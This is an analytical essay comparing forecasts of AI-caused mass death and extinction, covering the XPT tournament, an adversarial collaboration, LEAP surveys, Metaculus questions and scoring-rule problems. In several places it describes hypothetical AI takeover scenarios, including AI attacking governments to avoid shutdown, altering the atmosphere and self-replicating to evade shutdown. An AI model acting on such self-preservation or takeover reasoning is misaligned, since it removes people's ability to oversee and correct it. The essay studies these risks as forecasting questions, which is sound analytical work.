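Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may have received the highest extinction estimate because an AI system could hunt down survivors. A nuclear war would leave people alive in bunkers and on remote islands.

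### Why participants expected survivors

In the summaries Hadshar quotes, one team said the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the rest of civilization. Those tribes alone would keep the population above 5,000.

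A third team wrote that for humanity to survive the worst bioweapons, "it only takes a single uncontacted tribe" that isolates itself completely. This is a good argument against literal extinction but a weaker one against the event the Institute asked about, which included a fall in the population below 5,000. If the only survivors were one tribe of 300 people, that event would have occurred.

Another argument was that an AI system that wanted to avoid being switched off might attack governments and armies, but would have no reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea, who couldn't switch it off. One team compared the villagers to raccoons, which a hostile AI would also have no reason to exterminate. Some participants thought AI systems would rather control people than destroy them, or would look for resources in space, where they are far more abundant.

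The participants who gave higher probabilities replied that an AI system wouldn't need to hunt anyone. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet because computers work better in the cold. These scenarios get around both the difficulty of finding remote people and the lack of a motive to kill them, since a change in the atmosphere reaches every island. They also suggest why the ratio differs so much between forecasters. Someone who mainly fears an uninhabitable planet should give extinction and catastrophe similar probabilities. Someone who mainly fears an engineered plague should give extinction a much lower one. (Some participants also expected an AI system to invent weapons nobody has thought of, and it's hard to say how many survivors those would leave.)

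Several teams expected people to defend themselves. One mentioned the armed forces, some of them under water, of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, and another mentioned humanity's ability to adapt to massive changes. Such defences could prevent a catastrophe or keep one from causing extinction. The XPT's extinction question depends only on how low the population falls, so if 100,000 people survived and their descendants never rebuilt a civilization, that wouldn't count as extinction.

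Superforecasters thought both outcomes unlikely, but Astral Codex Ten infers that they thought AI was more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. It suggests three ways some people might survive: humans might win a war against AI, AI might help terrorists make a bioweapon, or AI might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. The last would be a permanent loss of control, which the tournament didn't ask about.

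The probability of existential catastrophe can be higher than that of mass death, because existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require mass death. A forecaster could without contradiction give 3% for extinction, 12% for mass death and 30% for existential catastrophe. One reader of Hadshar's post wondered what participants would have said about existential risk, and presumed that the answer would lie between their figures for extinction and mass death. A member of the project replied that the organisers had probably chosen those two outcomes because they are easier to define.

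### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during the discussions, and that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Early results haven't settled which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate,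 and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-run risk.

### A follow-up with people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what the Institute called an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views met in April and May 2023 to find out together why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the Institute chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The relevant result here is how the gap changed when the question changed.

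The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute counted extinction, and also "unrecoverable collapse", which could take either of two forms, both beginning before 2100:

- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break.

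This is much narrower than the philosophers' definition of existential catastrophe, since a prosperous humanity permanently controlled by AI systems would meet neither condition.

The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap. Participants also looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from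 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Changing the question had a much larger effect. The Institute also asked how likely it was that at least one of a set of bad outcomes would happen over the next thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI, whether deliberate, accidental or through misuse; a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI; and average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

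### The wider outcome or the longer window?

The thousand-year question differs from the main one in both outcome and time window, so it's unclear which difference brought the groups' forecasts closer together. A third question helps because it has a different outcome but the same deadline as the main one. The Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

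| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity dead within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' forecasts of 60% deaths as closer together than their forecasts of existential catastrophe. That's true of the ratio between the groups, which is 32 for 60% deaths and 167 for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is wider, at 31 rather than 20. Both groups thought mass death more likely than existential catastrophe. The sceptics' forecast was about eight times as high for mass death (1% rather than 0.12%), while the concerned group's was about 60% higher (32% rather than 20%).

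The wider set of outcomes includes more than mass death, so a fuller comparison needs an estimate of how much of the sceptics' 30% and the concerned group's 40% falls before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated theirs before 2100. If the sceptics spread theirs perfectly evenly, the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would contain about 2.3 of their 30 percentage points (30 × 77 ÷ 1,000). For the concerned group, suppose that 30 of the 40 points fall in those years.

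On these assumptions, widening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline would give forecasts of 30% and 2.3%. The gap between the groups would grow from 20 percentage points to about 28, while the ratio would shrink from 167 to about 13. Then extending the window to a thousand years would reduce the gap to 10 points and the ratio to 1.3. Only the longer window narrows the gap in percentage points, but both changes reduce the ratio by similar factors.

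The split is only approximate. If the sceptics expect most of the danger after the next few centuries, as some of their other answers suggest, less than 2.3 points would fall before 2100 and the time window would matter more. People who agree on the total may also disagree about what will happen, since someone who expects extinction and someone who expects widespread misery could both answer 35%.

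The two groups gave similar median probabilities, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and doubted long theoretical arguments that this time would be different. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

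The sceptics did not find their own figures reassuring either. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

The question about displacement didn't specify whether it would be good or bad, and some participants may have welcomed it. Permanent displacement would be disempowerment, which the study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes. This exclusion affected at least one forecast. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe during the project, one did so after shifting some probability to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

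## How many deaths count, and who could settle the question?

The XPT's lower threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, but people also forecast much smaller AI disasters. A forecast of an event that kills 50 people is easier to settle, because courts, newspapers and statisticians will still be there to confirm the deaths. A higher threshold is closer to what most people mean by doom, but if it were reached, fewer people would be left to confirm it.

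### From fifty deaths to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a higher threshold, estimating the chance that AI would kill about a million people within ten years.

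Questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, range from a 10% fall in population to extinction. Users write many of the questions, often under pseudonyms. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall within any five-year period, from any cause. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters assume that such a catastrophe occurs and estimate the probability that an AI failure would be the cause. In a 2019 question from the same series, they assume an AI catastrophe and estimate the probability that it would reduce the population by 95% or more. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, used the same proxy for extinction as the XPT, and jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, asked about extinction itself.

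| Threshold | Question by | Window | Which causes count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | By end of 2050 | An AI-driven event | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (mid-2026) |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Metaculus | Before 2032 | AI malfunction, without human orders or negligence | 80% (October 2025) |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Metaculus | Before 2032 | AI malfunction, without human orders or negligence | 40% (October 2025) |
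| About 1 million deaths | Samotsvety | Ten years from 2024 | AI; members differed on whether to include wars | 9.7% (October 2024) |
| Population down 10% within 5 years | Tamay | By 2100 | Any | 33% (October 2025) |
| Population down 10% within 5 years, because of AI | Metaculus | By 2100 | Mainly the deployment of AI | About 8% (33% × 25%, the latter from June 2026) |
| Population down 95% within 25 years, because of AI | Metaculus | By 2100 | Mainly the deployment of AI | About 2.5% (33% × 25% × 30%) |
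| Population below 5,000, because of AI | lbiii | Before 2100 | Extremely unlikely without AI's involvement in the preceding year | 2% (October 2025) |
| Extinction | jzima | Before 2100 | Any | 1% (October 2025) |

### What each threshold includes

LEAP's 62% refers to a threshold of 50 deaths, which a single plane crash can reach. It does not measure doom, since a person can expect an accident that deadly and still consider extinction far-fetched. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The superforecasters' median in LEAP was higher than the experts', whereas in the XPT superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than experts did.

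Experts gave the LEAP event a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year (62% × 25%). Metaculus forecasters gave 40% to a malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion before 2032. The Metaculus event requires more deaths or damage than the LEAP event and counts only malfunctions, so by the containment rule it should be less likely. But only 41 people had answered on Metaculus, and they were apparently so much more worried than the LEAP panel that their estimate was higher despite the stricter threshold.

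Damage in dollars is also open to dispute. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares questions on Metaculus with others on Manifold, a prediction market. One of its readers asked whether the roughly $1 trillion that the technology sector lost when the Chinese AI system DeepSeek went viral would count. One Manifold question avoids this problem by counting only direct damage. It also values each death at $10 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, whereas LEAP's threshold treats the same amount as equivalent to 50 deaths.

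The 10% threshold excludes any takeover in which few people die, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophic harm.

The five-year limit excludes slow decline. If people had so few children that the population shrank by 2% a year, it would fall by 9.6% in any five years, just short of the 10% threshold. After a century only 13% of the original population would be left, yet the answer to Tamay's question would still be no. The 95% threshold also excludes this decline, because *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of the Ragnarök series, defines near extinction as a 10% fall within five years that reaches 95% within 25.

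Births also affect whether a catastrophe counts. If 12% of humanity died within five years while births added 4%, the population would fall by only about 8%. That fall would be too small for Metaculus, but the deaths would count under LEAP's question about mass death, which is based on deaths among people alive at the start of the period.

### Nobody left to pay

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the market price of such a bet tends to be too low. Traders who bet "no" win in every future in which anyone gets paid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely, tried to avoid this problem on Manifold, a prediction market site. He set up a market on extinction before 2030 that closes before that year, without an answer. Before it closes, a trader who bought "yes" can sell at a profit if the price rises.

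When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared the two, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13% and an ordinary market on the same event at 5%. The gap may come from the incentive to bet on "no" or from the kind of trader Yudkowsky attracts. His remedy also has a drawback, because traders are betting on what other traders will think later and the outcome itself never corrects them.

Metaculus awards points instead of taking bets, but one user joked that the best strategy for extinction questions is still to enter the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster collects the points if humanity survives and nobody will care if it doesn't. Another user replied that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or the points will be worthless. A third put the chance that Metaculus still exists at 6%, that the user is still alive at 1%, and that such a user still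 cares at 15%, which multiply to about one in 10,000. At those odds, the points give forecasters almost no reason either to cheat or to get the answer right.

A longer life wouldn't solve the problem either. Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. (Even this can go wrong in practice: *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a popular forecasting site, isn't proper.) Let *f* be the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The two common rules, in the form that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give them, are:

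Brier score = 2(1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln *f*, from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

Here is how two forecasts of extinction would score:

| Forecast | Brier, humanity survives | Brier, extinction | Logarithmic, humanity survives | Logarithmic, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.9960 | −0.0010 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000002 | 1.9996 | −0.0001 | −9.2 |

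The Brier score barely distinguishes the two forecasts, whatever happens. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule because it penalizes confident mistakes much more, with an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the penalty. Whenever someone can compare the scores, the lower forecast scores better under both rules, and a forecast of zero scores best. A proper scoring rule works only if forecasters can be scored whichever outcome occurs.

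Forecasters can normally test estimates of small probabilities against many similar events. Out of 10,000 such events, about ten should happen if the probability of each is 0.1%, and about one if it is 0.01%. Extinction estimates can't be tested this way because humanity can go extinct only once. Under the 5,000-person proxy, somebody could in principle be alive to settle the question, but a few thousand scattered survivors would have no way to count one another.

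### Asking about something nearer

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can be scored on events whose outcomes will soon be known, but those outcomes may provide little evidence about the distant event that matters.

A million deaths within ten years is a compromise, because it would be a disaster on a historic scale but most people would survive it. Yet even the members of Samotsvety found it hard to estimate, and their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One member gave artificial superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade. With a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, that member's overall estimate was 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). This included wars fought with AI, but another member wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI should count. A third wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

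Karger and colleagues suggest using a cluster of early warning signs rather than one event. Each sign should be strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that it adds information. Sufficiently informative signs are hard to find, since even the best indicators in the adversarial collaboration would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, for at least half of the participants in each group, there was a question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle that revealed whether AI had caused an existential catastrophe, which is useful but far from enough to settle the argument.

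Forecasters can also ask about a chain of events, with each question assuming that the previous event has happened. The Ragnarök questions work this way. The resulting probability of a 95% fall in population is only 2.5%, but each of the three probabilities behind it is at least 25%. People find probabilities of that size easier to judge than very small ones.

The weakness of multiplying forecasts is that an error in any of them carries into the result. In October 2024, the same three forecasts were 30%, 37% and 68%, which multiply to about 7.5%, three times the recent result. Most of the difference comes from the last question, which was at 68% with 226 forecasters in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* and at 30% with 309 about a year later. Different people also answer each question, so the product may not be anyone's actual belief. The last forecast can't be tested unless an AI catastrophe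 happens first.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes Metaculus forecasts that seem to contradict each other. At the time, the site's forecast was 0.3% for extinction by 2100, while its Ragnarök questions implied about 12% for a 95% fall in population. The 12% figure dropped to 3.7% when Metaculus gave more weight to users with better track records.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from treating the two outcomes as one. A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people. Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below that number. Multiplying this by the recent 2.5% gives about a 0.5% chance of extinction by this route, which is consistent with jzima's 1% for extinction from all causes. The 2% for AI reducing the population below 5,000 is harder to reconcile with that 1%. Rounding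 may explain part of the difference, and a few thousand survivors might recover. Also, only 76 people had answered lbiii's question, compared with about 1,800 for jzima's.

### Predicting the other team

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In this method, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. Forecasters learn their scores within days.

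Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate how rewarding people for matching answers could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the research, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same answer, then 500 million is the only answer that makes sense.

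That last assumption is doubtful for AI. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT studied the question for months and still disagreed.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on events whose outcomes would be known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, measured by a Brier score, and another, the reciprocal group, prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They drew the third group's winners at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group without an incentive. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty.

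This is good evidence that people make an effort when their reward depends on matching a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters on that panel were competing for accuracy on real events. Two teams forecasting extinction have no real outcome to aim at, so if both make the same mistake, everyone still gets a good score.

The method can also discourage a forecaster from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help someone whose argument the others have heard and rejected. A forecaster who believes extinction is 30% likely, and knows that the other team's median will be 1%, earns the most by answering 1%.

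## By what date, and on what condition?

Two forecasters can agree on what counts as doom and still give very different figures. One may be considering the next ten years and the other the whole century, or one may assume that very capable AI will arrive while the other doubts it. When AI Impacts added "within the next 100 years" to its question in 2023, the estimates fell only slightly, but a shorter deadline can make a much larger difference.

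### From ten years to a century

*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%. Many forecasting questions run to 2100 instead, so their answers have to be converted before we can compare them with a ten-year figure. The simplest method assumes that the hazard, the probability of an event in a given year if it hasn't already happened, is the same every year.

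If the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, the chance of surviving the decade is 90%, and the chance of surviving two such decades is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The 74 years from 2026 to 2100 are 7.4 decades, so

P(extinction by 2100) = 1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly hazard of about 1.05%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 to get the chance over 74 years would give 74%, which is too high because humanity can die out in a later decade only if it survived the earlier ones. With a constant hazard, a probability *p* over *n* years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m*/*n*) over *m* years.

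Many people who fear AI expect most of the danger to come in one transition, when AI systems overtake humans. A constant hazard, which is a reasonable assumption for asteroid strikes, doesn't fit that view. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the transition will happen by 2036, gives humanity a 10% chance of dying out in it, and thinks humanity will be safe if it survives. This forecaster's probability of extinction is 10% by 2036 and still 10% by 2100.

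Another forecaster gives the transition a 50% chance of happening by 2036, is certain that it will happen by 2100, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% whenever it comes. The ten-year figure is again 10% (0.5 × 20%), but the figure for 2100 is 20%. So "10% within ten years" is compatible with 10%, 20% or 54% by the end of the century, or with more than 54% if the hazard rises. It rules out only figures below 10%.

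The right conversion depends on what someone expects to happen after the first very capable systems appear. The hazard may fall almost to zero if people can use reliable AI to guard against unreliable AI, but it may stay high if every new generation of AI and every new developer brings the same danger again.

In the XPT, the same people made forecasts for three deadlines, so the medians give a rough idea of the pattern of risk they expected over time. The table shows the average hazard for each period, calculated from the forecasts Hadshar reports for an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years).

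| Group | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.04% a year | 0.24% a year | 0.15% a year |
| Superforecasters | 0.001% a year | 0.036% a year | 0.028% a year |

Both groups' medians imply little danger in the 2020s, the most between 2030 and 2050, and somewhat less afterwards, though possibly no single participant held this view. Extending the experts' forecast of 0.35% by 2030 at a constant annual risk gives about 3% by 2100, but they forecast 12%. The same method gives 13% when it starts from their forecast of 5% by 2050. Starting from the superforecasters' 2050 forecast, it gives 2.0%, compared with the 2.13% they forecast. The method works better from 2050 because the first 28 years already average a quiet period with a dangerous one.

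An estimate can also have no end date. In a footnote to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the probability that AI ever kills us. If the yearly risk stays constant, even a tiny one becomes a near certainty over enough time. A risk of 0.01% a year amounts to 1% over a century, but 63% over 10,000 years. An open-ended estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the yearly risk eventually falls to zero, and we can learn little from it about the AI systems of the next few decades.

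Writers sometimes add a time frame that the original estimate lacked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but his remark mentioned neither extinction nor a date. The paper contrasts this figure with experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Amodei and the experts may still disagree, but nobody can calculate by how much from these figures.

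### Supposing that the AI arrives

King's list of possible meanings also includes the conditional probabilities that people die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that they die shortly after superintelligence arrives. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human work. In both cases the period starts when the technology arrives, so the forecaster doesn't have to say when that will be.

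A figure without any condition combines a view about timing with a view about danger. Let A be the arrival of the AI in question before some deadline, and D a disaster before the same deadline. Then

P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A) + P(not A) × P(D given not A).

The second half of the formula covers disasters that happen without that AI, for instance because people misuse a less capable system. Here are three invented forecasters who set that part to zero:

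| Forecaster | Chance that AGI arrives by 2100 | Risk of disaster if it does | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Ben | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Clara | 75% | 4% | 3% |

Alice's overall estimate is 15%, while Ben and Clara both say 3%. Ben agrees with Alice about how dangerous AGI would be but thinks it is only a fifth as likely to arrive, and Clara agrees with Alice about how likely it is to arrive but thinks it would be only a fifth as dangerous. Ben and Clara therefore give the same overall figure even though they disagree about both the likelihood of AGI and its danger.

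Ben and Clara will no longer agree once AGI arrives. If it came next year, Ben's estimate would jump to 20%, while Clara's would rise only to 4%. So Ben has reason to follow news about AI capabilities closely, but Clara would learn more from research on whether people can control such systems.

The size of these differences depends on the second half of the formula. If all three put the risk of disaster without AGI at 1%, Alice's figure would be 15.25% and Ben's 3.85%, a ratio of about four. The higher someone's estimate of the risk without AGI, the less their overall figure depends on when they expect AGI to arrive.

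### The XPT forecasts conditional on AGI

The XPT's organisers asked conditional questions about extinction only afterwards, in a follow-up survey. One question told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, and another told them to assume that transformative AI (TAI) had. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. It defined TAI as AI that raises world output in some year above 115% of the highest output in any earlier year.

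Hadshar gives these median probabilities of extinction:

| Condition | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| TAI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| TAI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

(The unconditional figures are lower than in the full tournament, 0.38% and 3%, because they include only the people who answered the later survey: 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts.)

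The superforecasters' median was more than four times as high when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the experts' was three times as high. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this condition and six times with it. Different timelines therefore seem to explain only part of the disagreement. Most of it remains when both groups assume that AGI has arrived, so it must concern what happens next. Under the TAI condition, the experts' median was only three times the superforecasters', but with so few experts, the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance.

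*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying this by the 1% conditional risk gives 0.13%, a little over half of their overall 0.225%. The other 0.095 points must come from futures without AGI by 2070, in which the risk is about 0.11% (0.095 ÷ 0.87). Some of those futures have AGI by 2080 or 2090, so the remainder isn't all risk from weaker AI. Medians don't have to fit the formula exactly, but these fit well enough to suggest that the superforecasters' estimates were consistent.

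The wording also changed between the two surveys. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was only about the probability of human extinction. It left out the tournament's 5,000-person threshold and didn't specify AI as the cause, so some participants could have included nuclear war. Counting other causes probably had little effect, because the superforecasters' medians for extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to only about 0.1%, far too little to explain a rise to 1%.

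Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' figure but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts' answers fit a dangerous transition that is mostly over by 2100, while the superforecasters' fit a small risk that continues. The sceptics and concerned participants in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* differed in the same way over a thousand years. Comparing estimates for 2100 therefore includes almost all the danger the experts expect by 2200, but only a third of what the superforecasters expect.

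Some conditions matter less. Samotsvety's 13 forecasters gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, while the XPT superforecasters gave only a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. Samotsvety's estimate was conditional on no other catastrophe coming before sufficiently advanced AI. Even if an earlier catastrophe had a 10% chance and would rule out a takeover, removing the condition would lower the estimate only to 22.5%, so the condition can't explain much of the gap. The difference in outcomes may explain more, because AI systems could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe.

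### Slow and rapid progress

Estimates can also be conditional on how fast AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute used two such conditions in the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of the people alive at a given moment die within the following five years.

The slow scenario describes a world in 2030 where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

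| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. One reason may be that the scenarios specify only what AI can do by 2030. AI in the slow-progress scenario can catch up after that, and most experts seem to think it would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

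(AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.)

So the 2% under slow progress includes futures where AGI arrives in 2045 or 2070, and isn't the risk in a world without AGI. An expert could consider AGI equally likely to arrive in both scenarios and still give a lower figure for the slow one because people would have longer to prepare. Another might think preparation makes no difference, but give a lower figure because slow progress until 2030 makes AGI less likely to arrive at all. We can't tell these two views apart from the medians, though the written explanations fit the first better. Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about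 whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards first.

#### How likely is rapid progress?

The figures without a scenario lie between the other two, as they should if experts consider both kinds of future possible. One can even work out how much weight on rapid progress would produce them. Let *w* be that weight. For 2030,

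0.3% = *w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 0.08%,

which makes *w* about 24%. For 2050 the same calculation gives 25%.

The Institute's first LEAP report, from 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the Institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match. The 23% figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion that experts give rapid progress a 25% chance.

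With numbers adapted from titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The right answer to the Institute's question is 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), not 23%. Many respondents probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is, and one superforecaster admitted doing so, so nobody knows exactly what the 23% measures. The Institute corrected its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes the new version.

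The Institute asked the complicated question so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. A condition needs a resolution criterion as much as an outcome does. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions about the panel's vote, which would provide both the experts' beliefs and forecasts that can be scored.

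The agreement between 23%, 24% and 25% may therefore be a coincidence. The 2025 question also had a moderate scenario, and such futures must account for some of the risk in the unconditional figures. If so, the weight on rapid progress is lower than the calculation suggests. Also, an unconditional median doesn't have to be a weighted average of conditional medians.

#### What a fivefold difference means

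The experts imagined two scenarios, one with slow progress and one with rapid progress. No experiment could compare the deaths in each, so the comparison shows what experts believe about speed and risk but doesn't test whether they are right.

Even if they are right, slowing AI down might not divide the risk by five. Suppose that rapid progress is most likely when companies race each other and governments leave them alone. An expert who imagines rapid progress will then also imagine weak oversight, which will account for part of the higher figure. A policy that slowed progress without improving oversight would reduce the risk by less than the fivefold difference implies. The Institute says only that the scenarios help it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

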